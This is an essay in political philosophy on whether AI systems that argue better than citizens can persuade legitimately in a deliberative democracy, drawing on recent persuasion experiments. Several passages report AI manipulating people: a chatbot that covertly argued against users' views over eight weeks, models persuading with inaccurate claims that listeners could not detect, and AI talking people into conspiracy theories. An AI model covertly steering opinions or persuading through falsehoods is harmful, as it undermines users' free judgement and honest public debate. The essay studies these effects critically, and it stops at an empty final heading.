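# Deliberative democracy and AI systems that argue better than citizens

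## What makes persuasion between citizens legitimate?

Deliberative democracy is the view that political decisions are legitimate when they result from, or could be justified in, reasoned exchange among free and equal citizens. A legitimate decision has a rightful claim on the people it binds. It may still be mistaken or unpopular, and a dictator's wise decree may have no legitimacy. The view took its present shape in the late twentieth century, chiefly through the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the American political theorists Joshua Cohen, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson.

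Deliberative democracy relies heavily on people persuading one another, so its theorists need an account of which persuasion is legitimate. They developed theirs for speakers who differ in wealth, schooling and eloquence but are all human and mostly fellow citizens. AI systems now argue about politics in text with anyone who replies, and in recent experiments they have changed opinions more than expert human persuaders did. Whether persuasion by AI could ever be legitimate depends on what makes persuasion between citizens legitimate.

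### Counting votes and giving reasons

The main rival to deliberative democracy is the view that democracy adds up preferences, which Gutmann and Thompson (2004) call the aggregative conception in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*. Aggregative democrats take people's preferences as given and look for a fair or efficient way to combine them, such as holding a vote, letting elected representatives vote, or having officials put the preferences through a cost-benefit analysis. Citizens don't have to give reasons for their preferences. On this view, campaign debate does roughly what advertising does in a market.

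Gutmann and Thompson grant that making decisions by adding up citizens' existing preferences has attractions. Votes yield definite results, the procedures are fairly uncontroversial, and it is less paternalistic not to judge anyone's preferences. But they object that this method also accepts the existing distribution of power, fair or not, and gives citizens no process through which they might come to see that distribution differently.

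Gutmann and Thompson's worked example is Oregon in the early 1990s, where the state had to ration treatment under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. A state commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by cost and benefit, and placed capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After an outcry, officials could no longer defend the list. The commission then sponsored community meetings, where it presented proposals, and returned with revised versions. Most observers thought the final list was better than the original, and when legislators saw which treatments the budget would still cut, they found more money. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Gutmann and Thompson chose the case and there is no comparison case in which the state simply held a referendum. They also point out that the poor citizens who would bear the rationing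 were absent from the process.

Deliberative democrats still accept voting. Talk rarely ends in consensus, and in Oregon the legislature settled the remaining disagreement by majority vote. They differ from other democrats in where they think a vote's authority comes from. *Democratic legitimacy and deliberative theory* quotes the political theorist Bernard Manin, who located it in the process by which people form their will, rather than in a will they already had before anyone spoke. If Manin is right, whoever helps form citizens' opinions also affects the legitimacy of the result. A deliberative democrat therefore has to care about what changed voters' minds even when they weren't misinformed and the count was honest, whereas an aggregative democrat can be fairly relaxed about it.

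### Speech that seeks agreement and speech that seeks an effect

Jürgen Habermas supplied the most influential way of sorting good persuasion from bad. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he distinguished communicative action from strategic action. Communicative action is speech aimed at reaching understanding through reasons that the hearer may accept or reject, while strategic action is speech or conduct aimed at producing a chosen effect in others. Threats and bribes are openly strategic. Lies and manipulation are covertly strategic, since they work only while the hearer takes them for honest talk.

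In communicative action, a speaker who says something in earnest implicitly makes validity claims, which the hearer may accept or reject. INFLIBNET's *Neo marxist perspectives*, a university course text, lists three such claims, to truth, to rightness and to truthfulness (or sincerity). Suppose a councillor tells a public meeting, "Hardly anyone rides the number 12 bus after eight, so we ought to stop it and spend the money on the daytime service."

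- She claims that something is true. A resident can ask for the passenger figures.
- She claims that something is right. A nurse on night shifts can answer that it is unfair to strand the few who have no other way home, however few they are.
- She claims to mean it. Someone can ask whether her cousin still owns the taxi firm.

If the councillor is acting communicatively, she owes an answer to each challenge, and the answer may go against her. But if she mentions two assaults at the bus stop only because a pollster told her that older residents will back almost anything once they hear about crime, she is acting strategically, even if the assaults happened exactly as she describes. She picked the fact for its effect and would have swapped it for another if the pollster had told her to. The difference lies in the speaker's aims, so a transcript of the meeting won't always reveal it. That is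 a problem with councillors, and a bigger one with a speaker whose aims are hard to establish or who may have none in the ordinary sense.

Habermas also described the conditions under which communicative action would run undisturbed, and called them the ideal speech situation. The online encyclopedia WordDisk gives the rules in the form that people usually cite. In plainer words:

1. Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
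2. Anyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may use coercion, from inside the discussion or outside it, to stop a speaker exercising those rights.

Under these rules, only what Habermas called the force of the better argument can settle the matter, not threats, status or money.

None of the listed rules limits how good a speaker may be. Somebody who wins every exchange by knowing more and answering faster breaks none of them, provided the others may still speak and object. That may be the whole point, since the better argument ought to win whoever makes it. Or Habermas may have been picturing rough equals and seen no need for a rule about anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives this second reading a little support. It traces his ideal to the salons of early modern Europe, where people who treated each other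 as equals held inclusive critical discussions, free of social and economic pressure. But a person can treat others as equals while being much cleverer than they are, so this doesn't settle the question.

### Cohen's ideal procedure

Cohen (1989) turned the same intuition into a test for political decisions, under which an outcome is democratically legitimate if and only if it could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals. The test appears in *Deliberación y legitimidad democrática*, the Spanish translation of an English essay that Peter, in *Deliberative Democracy*, describes as very influential. Cohen then describes an ideal deliberative procedure that spells out what such an agreement requires.

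Deliberation is *free* when participants regard themselves as bound only by its results and preconditions, so that no prior authority dictates what they may consider, and when they treat having decided something together as sufficient reason to act on it. It is *reasoned* when people must state their reasons for proposing, supporting or criticising something, and expect those reasons, rather than their power, to decide whether it is adopted. Cohen adds that participants may reject a proposal that nobody has defended with acceptable reasons, even if somebody could have. A good argument therefore counts only if someone makes it to the people the proposal would bind.

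The condition of *equality* has two parts. Participants are formally equal when the rules do not distinguish between individuals, so everyone with the capacity to deliberate may put items on the agenda, propose solutions and offer reasons, and everyone has an equal voice in the decision. They are substantively equal when the existing distribution of power and resources does not shape their chances to contribute and carries no authority in the discussion. A planning hearing where any resident may speak for three minutes is formally equal. It falls short of substantive equality if a developer sends a paid consultant with a scale model and a woman who cleans offices in the evening can't come.

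Last, deliberation aims at a rationally motivated *consensus*, meaning that participants look for reasons that will persuade everyone committed to acting on the result. Cohen concedes that even under ideal conditions they may find none, in which case they vote under some form of majority rule. He thinks the search still matters, because people who have looked for reasons acceptable to all will probably vote differently from people who never tried.

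Cohen's four conditions don't settle how to treat skill in argument. He writes about power and resources, and a gift for argument is not obviously either, though an expensive education or consultant is a resource. He requires participants to recognise one another as having the capacities for exchanging public reasons and acting on the outcome. This reads like a threshold, so someone far above it has the same standing as someone just over it, and he doesn't say what to do about the gap between them.

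One worry about deliberation is that speakers will present private advantage as the common good. Cohen answers that having to find reasons others can accept will change what people want. For example, nobody can justify a policy to fellow citizens by saying that they want to be as rich as possible, so a person who has to keep justifying himself may come to want only as much wealth as others would find acceptable. This is an optimistic psychological claim, and it fits poorly with Cohen's objection, in the same essay, that the philosopher John Rawls rests the case for democratic politics on speculative judgements about psychology and society.

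Cohen's remarks on autonomy bear more directly on persuasion. He argues that a preference isn't autonomous if circumstances have largely fixed it. This is true of what the philosopher Jon Elster called adaptive preferences, which shift with circumstances without any deliberate contribution from the person who has them, as when a voter drifts to the political centre wherever the centre happens to be. In a more troubling case, Stoic slaves who see no prospect of freedom may deliberately set about wanting to be good slaves so as to suffer less frustration. Cohen denies that they are autonomous, even though they have thought it over and act on what they want, because their preference is a response to their subordination. Careful reflection by the person persuaded therefore isn't enough to make the result their own. The conditions under which they reflected matter too, and Cohen thinks his ideal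 procedure supplies the right ones because it neutralises relations of power and requires reasons.

### Reciprocity

Gutmann and Thompson start from lasting disagreement. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), which Gutmann discusses in *An Interview with Amy Gutmann* (2001), they recommend that citizens who differ on moral questions deliberate, "seeking moral agreement when they can, and maintaining mutual respect when they cannot". In Cohen's account, participants aim at consensus and vote if they fail to reach it. Gutmann and Thompson see this failure as often normal. In some conflicts, and abortion is their standing example, reasonable positions oppose each other and deliberation cannot make the underlying values compatible.

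The remaining obligation is reciprocity, which means that participants owe one another reasons and must themselves be open to being persuaded by reasons. Gutmann and Thompson ask for reasons that are "mutually acceptable and generally accessible". By accessible, they mean that the people addressed can understand the essential content and that the exchange happens in public rather than in one's own mind. An appeal to revelation alone fails because people who don't share the faith have no way to assess it.

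Expert knowledge is the hard case, and Gutmann and Thompson address it because so much of modern government depends on it. They say citizens may rely on experts on two conditions. The experts must describe the basis for their conclusions in ways citizens can understand, and citizens must have some independent ground for trusting them, such as a record of reliable judgement or an arrangement that gives other experts reason to check the work. Their example is the argument over invading Iraq in 2002 and 2003. The technical reports of the UN weapons inspectors could meet this standard, but citizens could not at the time assess the secret intelligence on which the Bush administration partly relied. Gutmann and Thompson would allow even secret evidence in principle, given good reasons for the secrecy and a later chance to challenge the evidence. Critics did later challenge the intelligence on Iraq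 and found it inadequate. The two conditions could apply, almost unaltered, to any speaker who knows far more than the audience.

In Gutmann and Thompson's account, people who enter a deliberation signal that exchanging reasons can change minds, including their own. A decision binds for a while, but those who lost may keep arguing and try to reverse it. Gutmann and Thompson think this prospect helps make losing bearable.

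Deliberative democrats disagree about why deliberation is valuable, and their answers affect whether they should welcome very able arguers. On a purely instrumental view, deliberation is valuable only because it leads to better decisions, so a superior arguer who reliably steers the public towards good policy should be welcome. On an expressive view, justifying a law to the people who must live under it has value in itself, because it treats them as more than objects of policy. It therefore matters who is justifying what to whom. Gutmann and Thompson hold that an adequate theory needs both views. They write that an official cannot rightly decide an issue just by claiming to know what is right for everyone else. The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a related demand: a law must be for the people, meaning just or effective, and also decided by the people, through a procedure that secures their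 voluntary consent.

### Ideals and actual meetings

No real assembly satisfies all of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas thought that even the salons probably never fully lived up to their own ideal, though he insisted that the ideal "was not mere ideology". *Inequality is Always in the Room* (Lupia and Norton, 2017) points out that, in the ideal, people describe their lives without having to filter what they say to suit existing imbalances of power. The title suggests that Lupia and Norton expect this to happen rarely, if ever.

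Cohen offers the ideal deliberative procedure as a model for institutions to mirror as far as possible, but it is a poor guide if they copy it too literally. Estlund's *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* discusses the New England town meeting, an example used by the free-speech theorist Alexander Meiklejohn. The moderator stops people from talking out of turn or wandering off the topic. Each of these rules restricts speech, yet the discussion would be worse without them, and everyone can still put forward whatever view they hold. So limiting how some participants speak does not by itself betray the ideal.

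Twenty years after his original essay, Cohen wrote that he and Habermas had stipulated away inequalities of power in order to show what reasoned collective decision looks like. Farrell (2009), *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power*, reproduces the passage. Cohen says there that real arrangements have to provide some basis for confidence that joint reasoning will actually prevail, and that gross inequalities of power undermine that confidence. His example is firms that can move their investment abroad at almost no cost, which are unlikely to reason with workers as equals about labour standards. Some pressure may be necessary before such parties will listen. Cohen denies that this reduces the later discussion to bargaining, just as needing an espresso to concentrate on a proof does not make it any less a proof.

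Farrell, a political scientist, liked the argument, but commenters on his post raised useful challenges. One thought the espresso comparison fails, because fear of what the other side will do can bias a political judgement in a way that caffeine cannot bias a proof. Another argued that nobody can tilt a procedure against the powerful without first deciding that the powerful are wrong on the merits, which is what the procedure was meant to find out. A third replied that one might knowingly accept a greater risk of a wrong answer to encourage people who lack the confidence to speak. The last two comments apply at least as well to a dominant arguer as to a rich one, because if the strongest speaker is usually right, holding that speaker back makes a wrong answer more likely.

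A discussion with a vastly superior AI would violate the ideal speech situation or Cohen's conditions, but so do discussions in a parish council, so the violation alone proves very little. Citizens already argue with barristers, lobbyists and professional campaigners, and few deliberative democrats conclude that public debate is therefore worthless. AI has to be compared with existing discussion, by asking which conditions it would make harder to meet, whether it might make some easier to meet, and whether confidence that joint reasoning will prevail could survive the change. The answer may also depend on the AI's role. An AI interlocutor argues with a citizen directly. An AI mediator gathers or reconciles what citizens say to one another. Organisers have tried this in some mini-publics (small, usually randomly selected groups of citizens who study an issue and make recommendations). An AI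 delegate argues on behalf of one citizen.

### What a far better arguer puts in doubt

AI systems that argue better than citizens seem most obviously to threaten equality. Formal equality looks safe enough, since an AI can take turns like anyone else and has no vote. The threat to substantive equality depends on whether superior skill in argument is like wealth and power, which ought not to shape people's chances to contribute, or like good arguments, the one advantage that ought to count. Deliberative democrats also disagree about what should be equal. Some want each citizen to have the same fair chance to affect the outcome, while others want each to affect it to the same degree. A brilliant speaker threatens the second kind of equality far more plainly than the first.

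If legitimate persuasion requires reciprocity, the difficulty with AI persuasion lies in the speaker. Gutmann and Thompson ask participants to give reasons that others can assess and to be open to reasons in return, and Habermas also requires them to mean what they say. An AI system can produce reasons, but its fluent replies are weak evidence about whether it is open to other people's reasons in the relevant sense, whether it can be sincere or insincere, and whether it can owe anything to people with whom it shares no laws.

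Cohen's test refers to *free* agreement, and nobody has threatened, bribed or lied to the citizen who comes away convinced. They changed their mind because they heard an argument they could not answer, which is how deliberation is meant to work. But they might also have been unable to answer an equally skilful argument for the opposite conclusion. If so, it is unclear whether they were persuaded by the force of the better argument or by the skill of the arguer.

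## How much better than people do AI systems argue?

If AI systems argued about as well as a good barrister, deliberative democrats could treat them as they treat barristers. The strongest evidence that AI systems argue better comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and supported the research. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They preregistered all four, filing the designs and main analyses before collecting any data.

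### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

In the first three experiments, each participant rated how far they agreed with one of ten statements about UK policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a live text chat with a persuader who argued for the statement, typically for six exchanges and about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and nobody told participants which. A comparison group instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. A shift of 5 percentage points (pp) means that people who talked to a persuader ended up, on average, 5 points closer to full agreement than the comparison group.

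The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders, three of them chosen for skill or experience. They started with 132 ordinary users of Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They also ran a four-round knockout tournament among 1,154 Prolific users and invited roughly the top tenth. The third group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the statements that everyone would argue for, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively, and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The last group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. Everyone except the ordinary Prolific users competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

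| Human persuaders | Number | Their shift (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The champion debaters beat the random laypeople by 3.6 percentage points, and AI beat the debaters by 4.6. Among participants who began by opposing the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the kind of persuader.

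Even the best human persuaders seem to have been less persuasive than the average AI. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, the highest estimate, for a debater, was 9.9 pp, while AI averaged 13.9. Each debater held only about twenty conversations, so the individual estimates are rough, and the statistical method pulls them towards the group average. But without that adjustment, only 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, and the researchers would have expected about 16 by chance. AI was also more persuasive on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Its lead was a little larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 against 5.4 pp).

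The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or a canvasser. The canvassers should have had an advantage, since their firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and AI increased it by about 21p. A pound that someone has just received is easy to give away, so this is weak evidence about large donations or votes.

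Two papers from December 2025 had already shown that chatbots can move political opinion, but they didn't settle whether chatbots could beat experts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) found that a conversation with an AI moved British participants 41 to 52% more than a static AI-written message. The other paper, in *Nature*, tested chatbots on voters during national election campaigns. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), the chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points.

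### Why AI wins

The most obvious difference between the AI and the debaters was speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by improving the humans and slowing down the AI.

The researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). Their deficit against the AI, measured within the same experiment each time, fell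 from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

Slowing the AI down worked much better. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 51 words, sent after a delay of about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 percentage points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Speed limits look like a possible safeguard. The tie also suggests that, message for message, the AI wasn't arguing better than very good humans, at least when those humans had spent weeks preparing for ten topics of their own choosing. Few citizens will ever meet a person that well prepared on the topic they want to discuss.

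The researchers think AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved people. After adjusting for it, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. This part of the evidence is correlational, and the speed limit changed both length and delay, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers also can't say why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular person. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would be much harder to call responding to reasons.

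Claims didn't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted 75% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of all claims predicted 89%. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". People who heard inaccurate claims also felt they had learned just as much, which calls into question whether their agreement was free. This doesn't mean that AI won by lying, because accuracy varied widely between models, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so.

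*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that volume is always what matters. In two experiments with 2,193 American adults in total, AI models argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed, and the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI's persuasive effect did not noticeably weaken when its replies were roughly half as long, when people were warned that it would try to change their minds, or when a single message tailored to the person's belief replaced the conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

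I don't think this contradicts the British results, though it does narrow them.

Halving a reply is a much milder cut than the British speed limit, which removed about four-fifths of the words. The conspiracy experiment was also only large enough to detect a loss of around half the effect or more. And a few well-chosen facts may weaken belief in a conspiracy theory more than they change an opinion about policy, where much of the disagreement is about values. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do about as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. The coached debaters, who had eight hours with the AI's answers, still did worse than the AI, but they had to type everything from memory or notes because the software blocked copying and pasting.

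People may also argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Participants in pilot studies tended to describe an AI's position as fixed, so there was little point in trying to change it. This effect probably explains little of AI's lead over the debaters, since nobody told the participants in that comparison who was human. It could add to the lead in an honest deliberation, where people would know.

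### How long the effect lasts and how many people it reaches

Most of the effect wears off within months. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted the 4,055 people from their first three experiments, and 2,782 gave new ratings, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 pp. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves a little less weight than the main results. In the charity experiment, they found no remaining effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

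The effect fades less over shorter periods. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36 to 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. A citizens' panel that talked to an AI on Saturday and voted on Sunday would probably still be under most of the effect, while an electorate that voted ten months later would retain very little of it unless the conversations continued. Nobody yet knows whether repeated open conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

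A field experiment from November 2026 suggests that ordinary chatbot use may change opinions far less than these conversations do. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The last group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. (These are shares of people, so they aren't comparable with the shifts on the 0 to 100 scale.)

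Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. This seems right about covert manipulation of people who are using a chatbot for something else. The result is less informative about whether covert arguments are weak, because people may rarely discuss any one economic policy with a chatbot, so the arguments may seldom have come up. The open conversation did have a large effect, which confirms the laboratory finding.

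Other researchers also think getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult at scale. Simon makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), citing an estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters. Traditional campaigning costs $100, so the saving is real but modest.

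Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections and found almost none. His most useful figures come from a campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two to three in every thousand targeted voters. As weaker evidence, he notes that Republicans did most of the spending on AI-generated advertisements and then did worse than the polls predicted, but advertisements don't converse with voters, and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

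The shortage of attention is less reassuring for deliberative democracy than for elections, because the people who take deliberation most seriously may be the most exposed to AI persuasion. A mini-public recruits people, pays them and asks them to listen carefully to arguments for hours. Organisers who let an AI take part in the discussion would recreate the conditions under which AI was most persuasive. So would a conscientious citizen who sits down to argue with a chatbot about how to vote.

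### What "superhuman" means here

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. AI has achieved this in text conversations, if superhuman persuasion means moving people's stated opinions further, on average, than the best human groups tested so far. The experiments support little more than that, because the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers and no rival persuader argued the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better than the people they recruited, as might a friend or doctor the listener already trusts. Speech and face-to-face meetings could also favour humans, though the researchers cite studies that found only small gains from video over text.

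The newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from no later than spring 2026, and how much better their successors argue is an open question. In the *Science* study, as Simon summarises it, training a model specifically to persuade mattered more than making it bigger, so developers could probably build a more persuasive system without waiting for a more intelligent one. But if AI wins by supplying more claims, its advantage may be limited by how much a person can read and take in during 14 minutes.

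The harder case for democratic theory is an arguer as far beyond adults as adults are beyond children. Suppose a father wants to persuade his five-year-old daughter that the family should move to another town. He can roughly predict what she will say and choose reasons to suit her understanding. He could make a bad argument look as good to her as a sound one, even if he had to speak slowly and in short sentences and she had a week to think it over.

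A father's advantage over his daughter comes from understanding more, while the AI's measured advantage in these experiments seems to come mostly from how much relevant material it can produce on demand. Its advantage over well-prepared debaters disappeared when it had to write at their speed, and about half of the people who initially opposed its position did not end up supporting it. Participants did resemble the daughter in that they couldn't tell true claims from false ones, but a dishonest debater could exploit that weakness too. The evidence doesn't rule out later systems having superior understanding as well.

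The father could also have talked his daughter into staying. The experiments don't show whether AI could likewise persuade people either way, because it argued only for ten positions that the debaters had picked for being easy to defend. Nobody tested it on the opposite positions with the same people. Other experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, so it can evidently persuade in either direction on some questions.

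## What equality does deliberation require, and does a far better arguer break it?

The persuasion experiments gave humans and AI equal opportunities in one sense, because both argued for the same statements, in strict turns, with the same pool of listeners. But their effects on the listeners' final views were far from equal. Deliberative democrats disagree about which kind of equality matters, and some care about something other than equality, so it helps to compare their views using one example.

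Suppose a town council picks 130 residents by lot to decide whether to close the town centre to cars. At the start, 100 oppose the closure and 30 support it. One supporter, Miriam, is a retired trial lawyer and by far the best speaker in the assembly. She is honest, knows the subject and keeps to her three minutes, and over four weekends she changes many minds. Now suppose the same assembly meets without Miriam, and the organisers supply an AI system that argues for closure, chatting with each member on a tablet between sessions. It is as honest as Miriam and has no vote, and it changes more minds than she did.

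### Equal standing and equal opportunity

The least demanding view asks only that everyone have equal standing to speak and be heard, which is roughly what Cohen called formal equality. Besch (2018), in *On Robust Discursive Equality*, distinguishes a person's standing in an exchange of reasons from its "purchase", or how much difference that standing makes. He argues that people who owe one another justifications need formally equal standing, but not equal purchase. Miriam's neighbours can speak, question and object as freely as she can, so on this view they have no complaint about her, or about the AI, which stops nobody from talking. Besch adds that some inequalities of purchase are impermissible. This is plausible, but we still need to know which ones.

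Being heard may be more demanding than it sounds, because listeners have limited time. The political theorist James Lindley Wilson (2019) makes equality partly a duty of listeners, who must consider their fellow citizens' views fairly and without bias. He accepts persuasive advantages that come from talent and effort, but not those that come from listeners' prejudice. Miriam's advantage is acceptable on his view, so long as people aren't simply impressed by lawyers. The AI's might be too. But members who spend their evenings with the tablet and then half-listen to their neighbours would be failing in their duty to those neighbours.

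Most theorists of political equality want more than equal standing. According to Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, the orthodox view is that citizens should have equal *opportunity* for influence, the same fair chance to affect the outcome whatever use they make of it. According to *Which conception of political equality do deliberative mini-publics promote?*, people usually understand equality of voice in mini-publics in the same way, as equal opportunity for influence among the participants.

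The philosopher Harry Brighouse (1996) gave the best-known argument for requiring only equal opportunity for influence. In his example, Julian loves public life and Sandy would rather hone his psychic talents. Julian ends up with more influence, but nobody has wronged Sandy. This seems right, but it doesn't cover Miriam's case, because the neighbours she out-argued turned up every weekend and tried as hard as she did.

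Brighouse measured a citizen's available influence by the probability that she would get her way if everyone took part and we knew nothing about what anyone else wanted. Miriam's probability is higher than her neighbours', so the measure, taken literally, implies that her presence makes opportunity unequal. I suspect few of its supporters would accept this conclusion. Brighouse said he wanted to insulate politics from inequalities of income and wealth, but a gift for speaking is not a form of either, although money can help develop it by paying for a legal education.

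The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson (1997) offer a more useful test for the AI. They ask for equal opportunity of access to political influence, which includes "equality in the resources that any participant be allowed to employ" in deliberation. Unlike Miriam's eloquence, which is part of her, the AI is plainly a resource, and the organisers gave it to only one side. An opponent of closure could complain about this just as she could if the council had paid for the supporters' consultants and not for hers. Her complaint would be about who had the AI rather than how well it argued, so it would no longer apply if both sides had equally good ones. Whether that would restore equality more generally is a separate question.

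James Bohman (1997), another deliberative theorist, asked whether each citizen has the capability to take part effectively, for example by getting a concern onto the agenda and having others take it up. He thought this was a better standard than equal resources, because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. He called the lack of this capability political poverty. His standard resembles a threshold, so if everyone in the assembly is above it, Miriam can be far above it without wronging anyone, and so can the AI.

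However, whether I can take part effectively depends partly on who else is taking part. *Effective Opportunity and Democratic Deliberation* argues that minority speakers don't have effective opportunities unless they can also challenge the basic concepts in use. For example, a member who drives her disabled father to the pharmacy might think the assembly has misunderstood what "access" to the town centre means, but not yet be able to say how. An AI that quickly gave well-informed answers to all her objections, always using the existing definition, might keep her from ever working it out. A patient AI might help her find the words. No experiment has tested either possibility, and on Bohman's view, whether the AI is acceptable depends on which happens.

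### Equal influence

Wodak rejects the orthodoxy because of a case from Australian history. Voting is compulsory in Australia, but when Parliament gave First Nations citizens the right to vote in federal elections in 1962, it exempted them from the duty, an exemption that lasted until 1983. Legislators wanted to avoid international embarrassment, but they feared a backlash if Aboriginal voters appeared to affect an election. Overall turnout was about 95% in this period, but many historians and lawyers think turnout among First Nations citizens was far lower. Wodak argues that these citizens had the same opportunity for influence as everyone else but were less politically equal. He concludes that political equality means equal *influence*, with each citizen in fact affecting the outcome to the same degree.

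Wodak argues that racism wasn't all that was wrong with the exemption, because if the state had picked the exempt citizens at random, they could still complain of political inequality. This seems right to me about voting, where a state can make sure that everyone casts one vote. But it's much less clear that equality of influence makes sense for discussion, where people change one another's minds.

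If equality requires equal influence, both Miriam and the AI violate it. Wodak recognizes this problem, since some citizens will always be more passionate or persuasive than others. He argues that the point of political equality is for the state to treat every citizen as an equal co-author of the law. On his view, equal influence is a principle for regulating the state's conduct, and it requires much less outside the ballot box. The council would hardly treat Miriam as an equal co-author if it told her to argue less well, but it could leave the AI out without failing to treat any citizen as one. The council also chose to bring the AI in, so it is responsible for the resulting inequality.

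The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought equal influence was a bad ideal even in discussion. He set out his reasons in a 1987 article and summarised them three years later. *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* distinguishes political *impact*, the difference someone can make alone by voting or choosing, from *influence*, which also includes the difference they make by leading others to vote or believe as they do. Equal impact is too weak an ideal, because you and I still have one vote each even if a government censors only me, or if you own a newspaper and I can't afford a copy. Equal influence can therefore seem an appealing alternative.

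Dworkin separates two objections to the political influence of a Rockefeller. One is that he has more influence than other people. The other is that he has more money than justice allows, and that his political influence is an especially bad result because it helps him keep his unfair advantages. To find out which objection we hold, Dworkin asks us to imagine a society where wealth is fairly distributed but some people still have more influence because they studied harder, cared more or led admirable lives, and he sees nothing wrong with this society.

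He also thinks pursuing equal influence would damage politics. People who worry about having too much influence, or resent having too little, treat politics as a resource to divide when they should be trying to get the community's decisions right. A citizen who believes a policy is unjust should argue as well as she can, and campaigning under a self-imposed limit would be "a pointless minuet of deference".

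This is a good defence of Miriam. It is weaker against speaking limits in general, because a three-minute rule isn't self-imposed and a person can argue for the truth as hard as she likes within it. It also assumes a fair distribution of wealth, which no actual town has. And it gives very little reason not to limit the AI. Dworkin objects to limits on influence to protect people's moral lives, in which they act on their convictions about justice. If the council limits the AI, no citizen's moral agency is frustrated unless a citizen is speaking through the AI. The listeners might lose something, but that argument is about the quality of the discussion and needs a different defence.

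### Better decisions and social rank

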